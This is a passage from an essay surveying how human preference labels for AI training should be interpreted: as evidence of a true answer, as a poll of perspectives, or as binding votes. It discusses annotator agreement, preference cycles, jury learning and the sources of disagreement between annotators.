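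Anyone can find the reliable annotator without knowing the answers, by comparing how often each pair of annotators agrees. If the three annotators make their errors independently, the good one will agree with each of the others 58% of the time, while those two will agree with each other only 52% of the time. These rates imply reliabilities of 90%, 60% and 60%.

The same pattern of agreement also fits accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40%, because annotators who are usually wrong can agree with each other exactly as often as annotators who are usually right. The method settles on the answer in which they are usually right because it starts from the majority's choices. It can therefore correct the majority on particular pairs, but it can't detect that the majority is wrong in general. If most annotators shared a set of false beliefs about planets, and the project asked only about planets, the method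 would rate the astronomer as unreliable.

The method also assumes that each pair has a single true answer and that annotators' errors are independent given that answer. In its basic form, it assumes that an annotator's reliability is the same on every pair. Later models relax some of these assumptions, and a few let the true answer differ between annotators.

This view assumes that each comparison has a single true answer, and agreement rates don't test that assumption. InstructGPT's screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer, and the annotators were equally reliable and made independent errors, each was right about 84% of the time. But the agreement rate would be the same if nobody made an error and, for every pair of responses, 84% of people preferred one and 16% preferred the other.

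### When more judges help

The hope that many mediocre judges add up to one good judge has a mathematical basis. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if an odd number *n* of judges vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

When *p* is above one half, this rises towards certainty as judges are added. When *p* is below one half, it falls towards zero.

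| Number of judges | Majority right, if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each judge is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

Asking more people helps a project only if those people tend to be right about the question. On a subject with a popular misconception, asking one person at random would give better results than asking many.

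Independence matters just as much. Suppose that 30% of questions come with a wrong answer that most people find attractive, perhaps because it is friendly and confident. Each judge is right 25% of the time on those questions and 75% of the time on the others, which is still 60% overall. But a majority of 11 judges is right only 69% of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise that above 70%, because a large panel gets nearly all the misleading questions wrong. The judges' errors are no longer independent, because a question that one judge gets wrong is more likely to be a misleading one, which the others have probably got wrong too.

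Annotators can share a bias because the same contractor trained them, because they read the same advice in a shared chat room, or because they all like friendly answers. A larger sample from the same pool repeats the bias and makes the result look more certain. It helps to recruit people who are likely to make different mistakes, or to check some of the labels against evidence other than more judges' opinions. Coyne gives a related reason for diversity among annotators who assess harm: people can often foresee harms to others in their own situation that outsiders would miss.

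Condorcet's theorem can't show that there is a truth for judges to find, because it assumes that each judge has some chance of being right, such as 60%. When judges compare two condolence notes, it isn't clear what being right would mean.

### Taste without stated criteria

Agreement among strangers who had no written rule to follow would be better evidence of a real quality. If they favour the same things anyway, they are at least responding to something they share.

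Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, looked for such patterns in 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts. They collected decisions that people had already made, rather than asking anyone to compare responses, in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The decisions were verdicts by gatekeepers (such as whether a conference accepted a paper), selections by experts (such as prizes) and community votes (such as citations and Reddit upvotes). From these they made 42 tasks, each to predict from a text how people had received it.

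They then compared three models on every task:

- The program model used only checks that a computer can run, such as how many software tests a code change repaired.
- The criteria model added questions in words, which a language model answered about each text. One was whether the message with a code change explained what had changed and why.
- The full model was a language model trained on the texts and people's decisions as well as the scores on those criteria, so it could learn patterns that no criterion described.

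The amount by which the full model beats the criteria model is the part of predictable preference that stated criteria miss. Spangher and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing scores 0.5, so they calculated

$$\text{share captured by stated criteria} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

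For upvotes on Reddit stories, the criteria model scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria model therefore achieved 57% of the full model's improvement over the chance score of 0.5.

One objection is that the researchers may not have found the right criteria. They used four automated methods to propose them, and for the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665. To estimate how much the missing criteria would add, they used a technique that ecologists use to count fish. If most of the fish in each new catch are already tagged, few untagged fish remain. The later rounds of proposals likewise produced mostly familiar criteria, and the researchers estimated that the score could reach at most 0.668.

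The full model could also have learned things that predict success without making a text better, such as the time of day someone posted it. Accounting for these lowered its score on the Reddit stories towards an estimated 0.73, removing a large part of its lead. Spangher and colleagues put the missing share on this task at 34–43%.

Across whole fields, stated criteria captured at least 85% of predictable preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Individual tasks varied more, and the criteria missed up to 26% of predictable preference in mathematics tasks and 28% in coding tasks. The researchers had expected humour to be hard to explain, but criteria such as misdirection captured about 85% of what could be predicted about upvotes for jokes.

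These are shares of only what the full model could predict. With an AUC of 0.79, the model puts about one pair of stories in five in the wrong order. Personal taste and chance account for some unknown part of what it fails to predict.

When the full model and the criteria model picked different winners from the same group of texts, people had more often chosen the full model's pick, by 4.4 to 1 for citations of academic papers and 1.4 to 1 for accepted answers on a mathematics website. So the unstated part of preference is more than noise. If annotators' choices have the same structure, the rule view is incomplete, because people would be agreeing on more than any written standard contains.

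The missing part may still be possible to state. Two people read 50 texts per task that the full model had rated much higher than the criteria model, and described what the texts had in common. They mentioned clear writing, surprising twists and novelty, which are easy to name. Spangher and colleagues reply that such qualities are hard to spell out well enough for a language model to detect them. Novelty also depends on what else people have written, and a model trained on thousands of stories has more information about that than one answering questions about a single story. Some of the gap may therefore come from missing information. The researchers say they have only ruled out some other explanations, and don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge, meaning what people know but can't put into words.

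### Quality or culture

Even if much shared taste is unstated, it could be a response to a quality that any attentive person would notice, or something that members of a group pick up from one another.

Spangher and colleagues lean towards the view that labels reflect the norms of a group. Stated criteria missed most when a community voted and least when experts selected winners, and the missing share tended to grow with the number of people involved in a decision (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). In fiction, the criteria missed nothing about which stories appeared on best-of lists but much about which were upvoted. The researchers connect this with what the sociologist Harry Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, the norms that a group holds jointly and changes too often for anyone to write down. They also found that the criteria that predict citations agree only weakly with those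 that predict prizes. If everyone recognised a single quality, the match should have been closer. However, citations may go to useful papers and prizes to brilliant ones, in which case there are two qualities and neither has to be a mere custom.

An experiment on pop songs, which they cite, separates the possibilities a little better. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts had more than 14,000 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some listeners couldn't see what others had chosen. The rest were divided into eight groups, and each group saw only its own download counts. A song could top the chart in one group and come near the bottom in another. Yet the songs that listeners liked best without seeing any counts rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well. So both the songs themselves and the group affected how well a song did.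 But even the listeners who saw no counts shared a culture, since most participants came from a website for teenagers.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) runs into the same difficulty with research. It had AI agents read a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals, then measured how closely these resembled the papers human researchers in the field published in 2026. The proposals fell well short of matching them. This might only mean that the agents had ideas the community had overlooked, so experts also reviewed proposals without knowing which came from AI. They gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which is some evidence that the community had pursued the better ideas. But experts learn their field's taste along with its facts, so they might have marked ideas down just for being unfamiliar.

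A stronger test would be to train a model on one community's choices and see whether it predicts the choices of another community that has had little contact with the first. If it did, that would suggest that both communities were noticing the same quality.

### When a strong model disagrees with the experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) offers a good test of the evidence view because its judges were experts and the question was hard. Its benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and scores a model by how often it picks the proposal that an experienced researcher preferred.

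An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and said how confident they were. Each gold label comes from one researcher, who had to report strong confidence after the discussion and score the two proposals at least two points apart.

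Baig and colleagues compared these judgments with those of researchers who had taken part in a different discussion. Before any discussion, agreement was 53%, close to chance. Discussion alone didn't help: agreement across all the revised judgments was 49%. Agreement was clearly higher, at 68%, only for revised judgments made with strong confidence. Requiring a two-point gap raised the estimated agreement for the finished benchmark to 77%.

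This gives the evidence view some support, because confident, considered judgments matched those of people outside the conversation, as they should if both were tracking something real. Some of the original disagreements also came from mistakes. In 17% of them a researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9% one of the researchers didn't know about relevant earlier work. A further 23% came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, where somebody will turn out to be wrong. But of 353 revised comparisons between proposals on the same question, researchers made only 65 with strong confidence. The finished benchmark suggests that researchers can recognise some proposals as better, but it doesn't show whether most pairs contain a better one.

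In the original test, Anthropic's Fable 5 did best with 60%, and every other model scored within the range of chance. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments while the models had not. An author agreed that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked first. When Sarah Wang reran the benchmark with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, scored below it.

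Chance alone could explain a score slightly below 50%. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will score between about 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The actual range is wider, because the pairs reuse only 50 proposals and one odd judgment can affect up to ten pairs.

Careless labelling could not explain a score reliably below 50%. If the gold labels and the other researchers' judgments were equally accurate and their errors independent, agreement of 77% would mean that the labels are right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score about 87%. More random errors in the labels would pull that score down towards 50% but never below it. A model can score reliably below 50% only if its choices are negatively correlated with the researchers', which means that either the model has a systematic fault or the researchers share one.

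Baig and colleagues found direct evidence of a fault in the models. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. But when both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that the question drove 42% of their predictions. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs of this kind. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about four of the other 18 right, which is far below chance.

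If a newer model scores well below chance, the first possibility to check is that the model is at fault, and hiding the question is an easy way to do that. If its score stays low on proposals that answer different questions, the labels are more likely to be at fault. All ten researchers came from one fellowship programme or one research centre, and they may have learned the same fashions there. Their 77% agreement can't rule this out, because shared bias raises agreement just as shared insight does.

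Baig and colleagues note that other projects already measure research taste by how experiments turn out. If someone carried out both proposals in a pair, the results might show whether the researchers or the model had chosen better. But experiments would not settle all of the researchers' disagreements. In 21% of them, the researchers had weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and chances of success differently, and running the experiment would not show how much weight to give importance.

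## The view that a label speaks for the people who gave it

On a third view, a label always describes the person who gave it as well as the thing judged. That would explain why, when two researchers disagree about how much a proposal's importance should count, more information might change neither mind and a stricter rule would only impose one of their answers. It follows that "The longer condolence note is better" is incomplete without saying who thought so, and that a project that discards the labelers' names loses part of its data.

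The view has two versions. In one, labels are roughly like answers to an opinion poll, which measure what people think and can be inaccurate. In the other, they are roughly like votes in an election, which give people a say in what happens next, and the result stands even if they chose badly.

### Labels as an opinion poll

Researchers call the poll version perspectivism. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021), an early statement of it, urged projects to collect many people's judgments of each item and distinguished a weak form from a strong one. Sirotkina (2026) explains the difference in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*. Weak perspectivism assumes that a correct answer exists and that some annotators come closer to it than others, so it still ends with one label. Dawid and Skene's method is an example. Strong perspectivism holds that several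 valid answers can coexist and that correctness depends on the group. It keeps the full distribution of labels or predicts each group's labels separately.

In Sirotkina's data, about 5,600 American adults gave some 82,000 ratings of political images. Sirotkina trained a program on them to predict which groups would rate a new image more favourably. The groups that disagreed varied from image to image, so a photograph might divide people by party but not by gender. Sirotkina then ran the program on protest photographs that earlier researchers had scored for violence. It predicted that Republicans and conservatives would rate the images with higher violence scores more favourably than other people would. A single label, such as an average rating, would hide that difference. But political images are a favourable case for perspectivism, and Sirotkina doubts that landscapes or abstract patterns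 would divide people in the same way.

A second argument relies on two senses of the word "bias", one statistical and one social, which Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) distinguish in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*. If a project treats the average label as the truth, anyone whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. Someone from the community that a comment insults may recognise the insult when most annotators miss it, in which case any prejudice is in the average label.

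This is a good reason to keep the dissenting label, but it supports the evidence view at least as well, because the dissenter in the example knows something the others don't. Strong perspectivism needs cases where people disagree even though nobody has missed anything. Fleisig and colleagues think such cases exist, since reasonable people who fully understand a task can still hold different opinions about it. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) notes that some researchers prefer "human label variation" because "disagreement" might suggest that somebody is wrong, but it also warns that annotators misread guidelines and lose concentration. A project that keeps every label as a perspective will also keep those errors.

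A label also doesn't necessarily represent the views of the annotator's demographic group. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) report that group identity helps explain labels on some tasks, such as judging toxicity, but explains little on others, such as judging word similarity.

### What people say they want

If labels are a poll, it makes sense to ask people directly. PRISM, a public dataset about people's experience of chatbots, includes answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers who imagined instructing an AI system how to behave. They described in a few sentences the traits it should always show and anything they didn't want to see. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) records which values each answer mentioned and whether the person wanted or rejected each one.

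| Trait | Wanted it | Mixed or unclear | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Friendliness and care | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Behaving like a human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails on content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users' opinions | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Truthfulness came up in 49% of answers, and every other value came up in less than a quarter. Some people wanted a chatbot that felt like a real person, while others found the idea creepy or worried that it would replace human relationships. Some used the word censorship for what others called protection from harm. Many also attached conditions that a click on one of two responses cannot express, for example that a chatbot should never sound human unless the user asks it to.

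People who appeared to agree on wanting truthfulness often meant different things by it. Most said only that answers should be "factual" or "accurate". Among those who said more, some wanted to hear all sides so they could make up their own minds. Others asked for reputable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group asked for peer-reviewed or fact-checked claims. A few wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular, and objected to political correctness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that these people have different and potentially incompatible ideas of truth, which a single reward model is unlikely to capture.

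The evidence seems to support a slightly weaker claim, that these people differ mainly over whom to trust and how much dissent to report. People can differ on both and still want a true answer, and all of these people could accept that Venus is the hottest planet. The differences still matter for labels. In one PRISM conversation, a user who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines regarded the correct replies as propaganda. That user might well have asked for truthfulness in the survey and then chosen a false answer.

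The counts are approximate. Two people independently coded a tenth of the answers and reached a kappa of only 0.49, so deciding what somebody meant by "helpful" was a matter of judgment. The answers averaged 40 words and recorded what came to mind first. The 51% who didn't mention truthfulness presumably still don't want to be misled. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale make roughly this point when they warn against reading an omission as a rejection.

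### When majorities go round in a circle

A poll still has to be turned into a model, and this can fail even if every label is sincere and every annotator is consistent. Suppose there are three drafts of the condolence note. A is brief, B is warm and C offers practical help. Three equally large groups of annotators rank them as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
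| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B. Groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C. Groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each draft therefore beats one of the others by two to one and loses to the third by the same margin. Scores that matched these majorities would have to satisfy

$$r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$$

which would make A's score higher than itself. If the project compares each pair equally often, the best that a Bradley-Terry model can do is give all three drafts the same score. It then predicts a 50% chance for every choice, as though the annotators had no preference, when the real figure is always 67% in one direction.

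*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that in general, leaving ties aside, a set of scores can match every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. In a simulation with three responses, about 6% of the possible mixtures of rankings produced a cycle. With many responses, a cycle becomes almost certain if people's rankings vary at random and no response is vastly more popular than the rest. These results don't measure how common cycles are in real preference data, where some responses are plainly bad and nearly everyone ranks them last.

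A cycle shows that the majority doesn't always pick the response with more of some single quality, but such a quality could still exist. If A is the best draft, then the two-thirds who prefer C to A are mistaken about that pair, and the majorities on the other pairs can still be right.

Even when no cycle exists, the result depends on how a project counts. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the drafts A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) summarises a result showing that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses as the Borda count does. This voting rule in effect ranks options by their average share of the votes against each of the others. A averages 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B scores highest, although A would have won if nobody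 had written C.

Some researchers respond to cycles by giving up the single score. Nash learning from human feedback, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes, treats training as a contest between two models to write the response people prefer. When three notes form a cycle, the best strategy is to offer each a third of the time. A rival that always offered the same note, whichever it was, would then win half of the comparisons on average. This represents the divided population better than one fixed note does, but a user who wanted the brief note may still get the practical one.

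### Labels as votes

In the authority model, the third role Coyne describes, annotators have some right to determine how a system behaves because of who they are. Their labels are like votes in an election, so a developer who thinks they are wrong should still train the system as they decided. A poll, by contrast, shows that people are divided but gives a developer no particular reason to do what any of them want.

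Coyne thinks annotators have this right only if they are a random or representative selection of the public, so that together they form a kind of "mini-legislature", and the developers agree to be bound by their decisions. Signing up for annotation work is not enough. Developers seldom agree to this explicitly, but the way they set up the role can imply it. One might object that people who take a company's money and answer its questions have no independent authority over it. Coyne replies that governments also create and fund agencies, then leave them to act independently.

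Under this model, testing annotators against gold labels makes no sense, since there is no answer they are supposed to reproduce, and low agreement is no cause for alarm. The question should also make clear that annotators are making a decision, for example by asking whether the system should be able to produce a certain output, because this framing can change their answers. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people judged whether an outfit had certain features, and others judged whether it broke a dress code that banned those features. People were less willing to say that the outfit broke the code than that it had the banned features.

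Coyne's main example of the authority model is the method in *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022). *Jury Learning* starts from the problem that when people disagree about which comments are toxic, a program for detecting them has to follow some people's judgments over others', and training on majority labels makes this choice without anyone noticing. Its program learns to predict how each individual annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The person deploying it then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women with a certain mix of races and political views. The program draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and combines them. It repeats this with 100 juries and reports the median result.

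Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse the choices of 16. The annotators whose labels had shaped the existing program were 74% white, and the juries had 2.9 times their share of non-white members. Switching to the juries changed about 14% of the decisions on whether a comment was toxic. The changes were concentrated among comments that annotators had already disagreed about. So the choice of judges affects decisions, though the experiment doesn't show the new decisions were better.

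Jury learning makes the choice of judges visible, but it fits the authority model less well than Coyne suggests. A moderator picks the jury, and can pick one that represents nobody in particular. Seven of the moderators said they gave more voice to groups with more relevant experience or knowledge, which is a reason to trust those groups' evidence rather than to give them a vote. The jurors also never see the comment. The model predicts their votes, and few countries would accept even a good forecast in place of an election. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that racist jurors would produce a racist model, and that a platform might use its jury to avoid blame for its own decisions.

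### Why a wrong verdict can bind

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) argues that people sometimes have to accept a decision they have good reason to think is mistaken. He gives the example of a criminal trial, where the verdict binds people, within limits, whether or not it is correct. A jailer who believes that a convicted prisoner is innocent should not unlock the cell, and a neighbour who believes that an acquitted man is guilty should not punish him.

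Estlund doesn't think fairness alone can explain this. Flipping a coin is fair, and far cheaper than a trial or an election, but hardly anyone would feel bound by a coin flip that decided who went to prison. A jury's verdict has authority partly because the trial, with its evidence, cross-examination and deliberation, tends to reach the right answer. Experts may be right too, but that doesn't give them the authority to decide for everyone else, especially if other people can reasonably doubt that they are experts. Almost nobody has actually consented to their government, but Estlund argues that people can be bound as if they had consented when refusing would have been wrong.

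If this is right, it is not enough for annotators to be representative. Most annotators work alone and hear no arguments from anyone who disagrees with them. Estlund says that juries would lose the basis of their authority if jurors made little effort to reach good verdicts, and the same presumably applies to a panel of annotators who click through comparisons as fast as they can. A panel with time, evidence and a chance to deliberate would have a much better claim to settle what a chatbot should do.

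### What a vote cannot settle

The obvious objection is that no vote can make Mercury the hottest planet. The contest between two models doesn't solve this problem. Liu and colleagues show that when one response beats each of the others by a majority, the method leads the model to give only that response. If most of a perfectly representative panel preferred the Mercury answer, the model would give it every time.

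Defenders of both versions can agree with this. Sirotkina says that strong perspectivism does not deny that factual questions have true answers. The authority Estlund describes is over what people do. The verdict gives the jailer a reason to keep the cell locked, but it may give little reason to believe that the prisoner is guilty. Similarly, a panel could have authority over what a system should say but not over what is true. Coyne's example is the 2020 US presidential election. Who won is a matter of fact, but the public could reasonably have a say in whether a chatbot should take a stance or decline to answer.

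The reply succeeds, but a label that counts as a vote gives no assurance that the chosen response is true, so a company cannot use its panel's authority to vouch for its model's accuracy. The distinction also leaves open what should happen if the panel votes for the chatbot to tell people that Mercury is hottest. Coyne and Estlund both say that such authority has limits. A natural limit would let the panel have the chatbot decline to answer, but not state a falsehood to someone who asked in order to learn, though that limit comes from outside the vote. Since a click doesn't record the annotator's reason, researchers who want to know whether annotators believe the Mercury answer or merely think a chatbot should give it have to ask two separate questions.

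### Whether "constructed" means "not objective"

A bolder defence would deny that there is any independent answer for the panel to miss. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) seem to go partway towards this in *Position*, where they argue that every "ground truth", the set of answers developers use to train and test a model, is a human construction and not an objective truth.

People who hold this view apply it to measurements as well as opinions. Researchers who catalogued fresh craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if they had images of the spot from before and after the impact, so some recent craters were probably labelled "not fresh" because the researchers had no earlier image. Another team trained a program to sort the Martian surface into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. With five broader types, accuracy rose to 92%. Which set is right depends on what a mission needs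 to know. A popular dataset of mushrooms has only two labels, edible and poisonous. Its makers labelled every mushroom of unknown edibility "poisonous", and no record remains of which ones those were.

These examples show that people choose the categories and decide how to treat doubtful cases, but not that they choose the answers. Once researchers have defined a fresh crater, they can still be wrong about whether a given crater qualifies. Labeling an unknown mushroom "poisonous" is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't change whether the mushroom is poisonous. Högberg and colleagues call the process contingent "and therefore subjective", but contingency doesn't imply subjectivity. They themselves cite a medical imaging case in which undocumented processing had made a dataset artificially easy, and performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans. A dataset can mislead in this way only if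 there are facts independent of it.

Philosophers of science have argued that knowledge can be social and shaped by values and still be objective. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) apply this work to preference labels in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drawing on Helen Longino and Heather Douglas. On their view, a result can gain a kind of objectivity by surviving open discussion among people with different backgrounds, who are likely to notice one another's blind spots. A constructed ground truth could meet that standard, but ordinary preference labels mostly don't, because labelers don't have to defend their choices.

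Högberg and colleagues still offer useful advice when they recommend that developers publish the choices behind a dataset and test models against several ground truths built in different ways. That advice matters more for comparing condolence notes than for naming the hottest planet. Once someone has decided that "hottest" refers to a planet's surface, the answer is Venus no matter who is asking. Someone also has to decide what "better" means for a note, but different reasonable decisions would lead to different notes being chosen.

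### Combining the views

The three roles Coyne describes are hard to combine. Annotators cannot both stand in for the designers and have authority over them, because training them to agree with the designers removes the independence their authority requires. Standing in for the designers also usually conflicts with giving evidence, because reporting the designers' opinion is different from reporting the truth. The exception is when the designers just want the truth or the community's opinion.

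Authority and evidence work best together. Estlund's jury has both, because it tends to find the truth and its members are ordinary citizens picked at random. Coyne sees some tension between the two even here, because a juror who is supposed to represent a group may feel unable to vote for what the evidence supports.

Projects that mix annotators' roles carelessly can fail in several ways. Some defeat their own purpose, for instance by recruiting annotators to reflect community standards and then dropping those who disagree with the designers. Others leave annotators to guess their role, as InstructGPT's instructions did, which Coyne thinks may partly explain why agreement is often low. The most serious failure is to misdescribe the process in public. A company that says it deferred to experts or the people, while keeping control of the outcome, appears to have handed over responsibility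 that it still has.

Coyne's remedy is to stop collecting one overall preference and to use a separate process for each kind of question.

| Question | Whose judgment should count | Coyne's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Style: should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? | The designers', which annotators extend | No answer is objectively correct, and it is the company's product |
| Offensiveness: is it offensive to repeat the offensive words in a popular song? | The community's, as evidence of its standards | The answer depends on what the community thinks |
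| Political controversy: should a chatbot say who won the 2020 election? | A representative panel's, as a decision | Even where the facts are clear, declining to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy |
| Factual accuracy: is this dose of a medicine correct? | That of people who know, as evidence | The answer is objective, and designers have no special knowledge of it |

This is more sensible than asking one group of annotators for everything, but people can disagree about how to sort the questions. For example, how human a chatbot sounds could be classed as style and left to the company. But a third of the PRISM respondents who brought it up opposed human-like behaviour, some because they feared it would harm human relationships, and they might reasonably say that the public should decide.

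Someone also has to combine the separate judgments. Suppose experts confirm that Venus is the hottest planet, but the designers like the friendly tone of the Mercury answer. Someone must then decide how much the tone should count against the error. Coyne recognises this problem and suggests asking whether that decision, too, belongs to the designers, to people with relevant knowledge or to a representative panel. But someone has to choose among those three before any panel has met, and in practice that will be the developer.

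## Why judges disagree with each other and with themselves

Suppose a hundred annotators compare the two condolence notes and 70 choose the longer one. They may all be unsure, or they may be firmly divided. Or they may all agree that the longer note is more comforting and the shorter one more tactful, but 70 may have taken "better" to mean more comforting and 30 to mean more tactful.

If people are wavering, a project can collect more labels and average them. If they are firmly divided, an average hides the division, and it may make more sense to give different people different notes. If they have read the question in two ways, the project needs a clearer question.

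### What one label per person leaves open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that nobody can tell wavering from firm division if each annotator judges a pair only once. The labels then fix the overall split and nothing else. A forced choice can also hide people who have no preference and click on something anyway. All four of these populations would split 70 to 30:

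| What lies behind the split | Two different annotators agree | One annotator, asked twice, gives the same answer | Would say "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the longer note 70% of the time | 58% | 58% | 0% |
| 70% always pick the longer note, 30% always the shorter | 58% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% always pick the longer note, 60% have no preference and click at random | 58% | 70% | 60% |
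| 70% read the question one way and 30% another, and all answer consistently | 58% | 100% | 0% |

Two different annotators agree 58% of the time in every row, because both pick the longer note in 49% of cases (0.7 × 0.7) and both pick the shorter in 9%. Asking the same person again gives new information. Saravanan and colleagues show that

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

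where the first term is how often two annotators disagree, the second is how often one annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer, and τ measures lasting differences between people. (It is the variance of annotators' average answers, if the longer note counts as +1 and the shorter as −1.) When everyone wavers equally, the gap is zero. When people are firmly divided 70 to 30, it is 42 percentage points.

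Repeating the same comparisons isn't enough to reveal the ties. If half of the annotators picked the longer note about 94% of the time and the other half about 46% of the time, they too would repeat their choices in about 70% of cases, although none of them was indifferent. A "no preference" button would distinguish this group from one with ties, provided that people use it honestly.

Neither remedy distinguishes annotators with firm tastes from those who read the question differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can pass every consistency test. To find such people, researchers have to ask separately about comfort and tact, or interview annotators about how they understood the instruction.

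The result about repeats assumes that an annotator's first and second answers are linked only by their lasting tendency. Someone who remembers choosing the longer note may choose it again just to be consistent, which would make an unsettled judgment look settled. Reliable estimates for a single pair also take many repeats, and Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data. But a project with a few labels per pair could average the gap over thousands of pairs to estimate how much of its disagreement is lasting.

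Stronger assumptions can partly replace repeated judgments. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) assumes that annotators fall into distinct types, each following the Bradley-Terry model with its own scores. It proves that, outside special cases, paired comparisons across many items are enough to recover the types. The recovered types are only as reliable as the assumption that people choose this way.

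Real retests of preference labels are rare and small. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retested ten people after three days, and they preferred the same response both times in 68% of comparisons overall. Some of the other judgments may have moved to "about the same" rather than to the opposite response, but that is still a lot of change in three days. The 68% figure can't be compared with disagreement between people, because participants judged answers to their own ChatGPT queries and nobody else judged the same pairs.

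People can be more consistent with themselves when the question is different. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they later saw a pair again in reversed order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Allowing a one-point difference makes this a lenient test, and judging similarity may be easier than choosing a favourite. The same annotators agreed only moderately with one another about similarity of meaning (a correlation of 0.45), so at least some of their differences were probably lasting.

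### Difficult items, lasting habits and momentary slips

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide disagreement into more parts, using a model from psychology and survey research. Its simpler version assumes one true label per item:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Y is the answer that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t*, and μ is the truth about the item. The other terms are the item's difficulty (β), the annotator's lasting tendency (ρ) and momentary noise (σ). The planet question is difficult because Mercury's closeness to the Sun misleads people. An annotator who knows no astronomy will tend to get such questions wrong, and an astronomer may click the wrong answer when tired. Since most labels are categories, not quantities, Chew and colleagues treat the sum as a leaning towards the correct label and convert it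 into a probability.

Truth and difficulty both depend only on the item, so we can estimate only their sum from labels alone. If most annotators choose Mercury as the hottest planet, Mercury may be the hottest, or Venus may be the hottest and the question hard. Separating truth from difficulty requires knowing the truth from another source. Chew and colleagues used the annotators' consensus as the truth, so their model has the same weakness as Dawid and Skene's method when most people are wrong.

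The second version gives each annotator a truth of their own:

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

The new term, δ, is annotator *i*'s lasting departure from the shared interpretation of item *j*. It would capture, for example, an annotator's view that long condolence notes are intrusive. In this version, annotators make a mistake only when they give a label that they would not stand by on reflection. Disagreements can still come from tiredness or carelessness rather than interpretation. δ would also capture a firm but false belief, such as that Mercury is the hottest planet, so a good fit would not prove that a disagreement was faultless.

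To find out which version suits a task, Chew and colleagues examined whether annotators accepted each other's reasoning and their own. They used an existing dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote an explanation. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without being told whose it was.

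If there is one shared truth, acceptance should depend mainly on the item, since everyone will struggle with the same confusing sentences. If annotators have truths of their own, it should depend mainly on who wrote the explanation and on the pairing of writer and judge, since like-minded people will accept each other's reasoning. A statistical model of 7,710 judgments gave these variances:

| Source of variation in acceptance | Variance |
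|---|---|
| Who judged the explanation | 1.16 |
| Which item it concerned | 0.94 |
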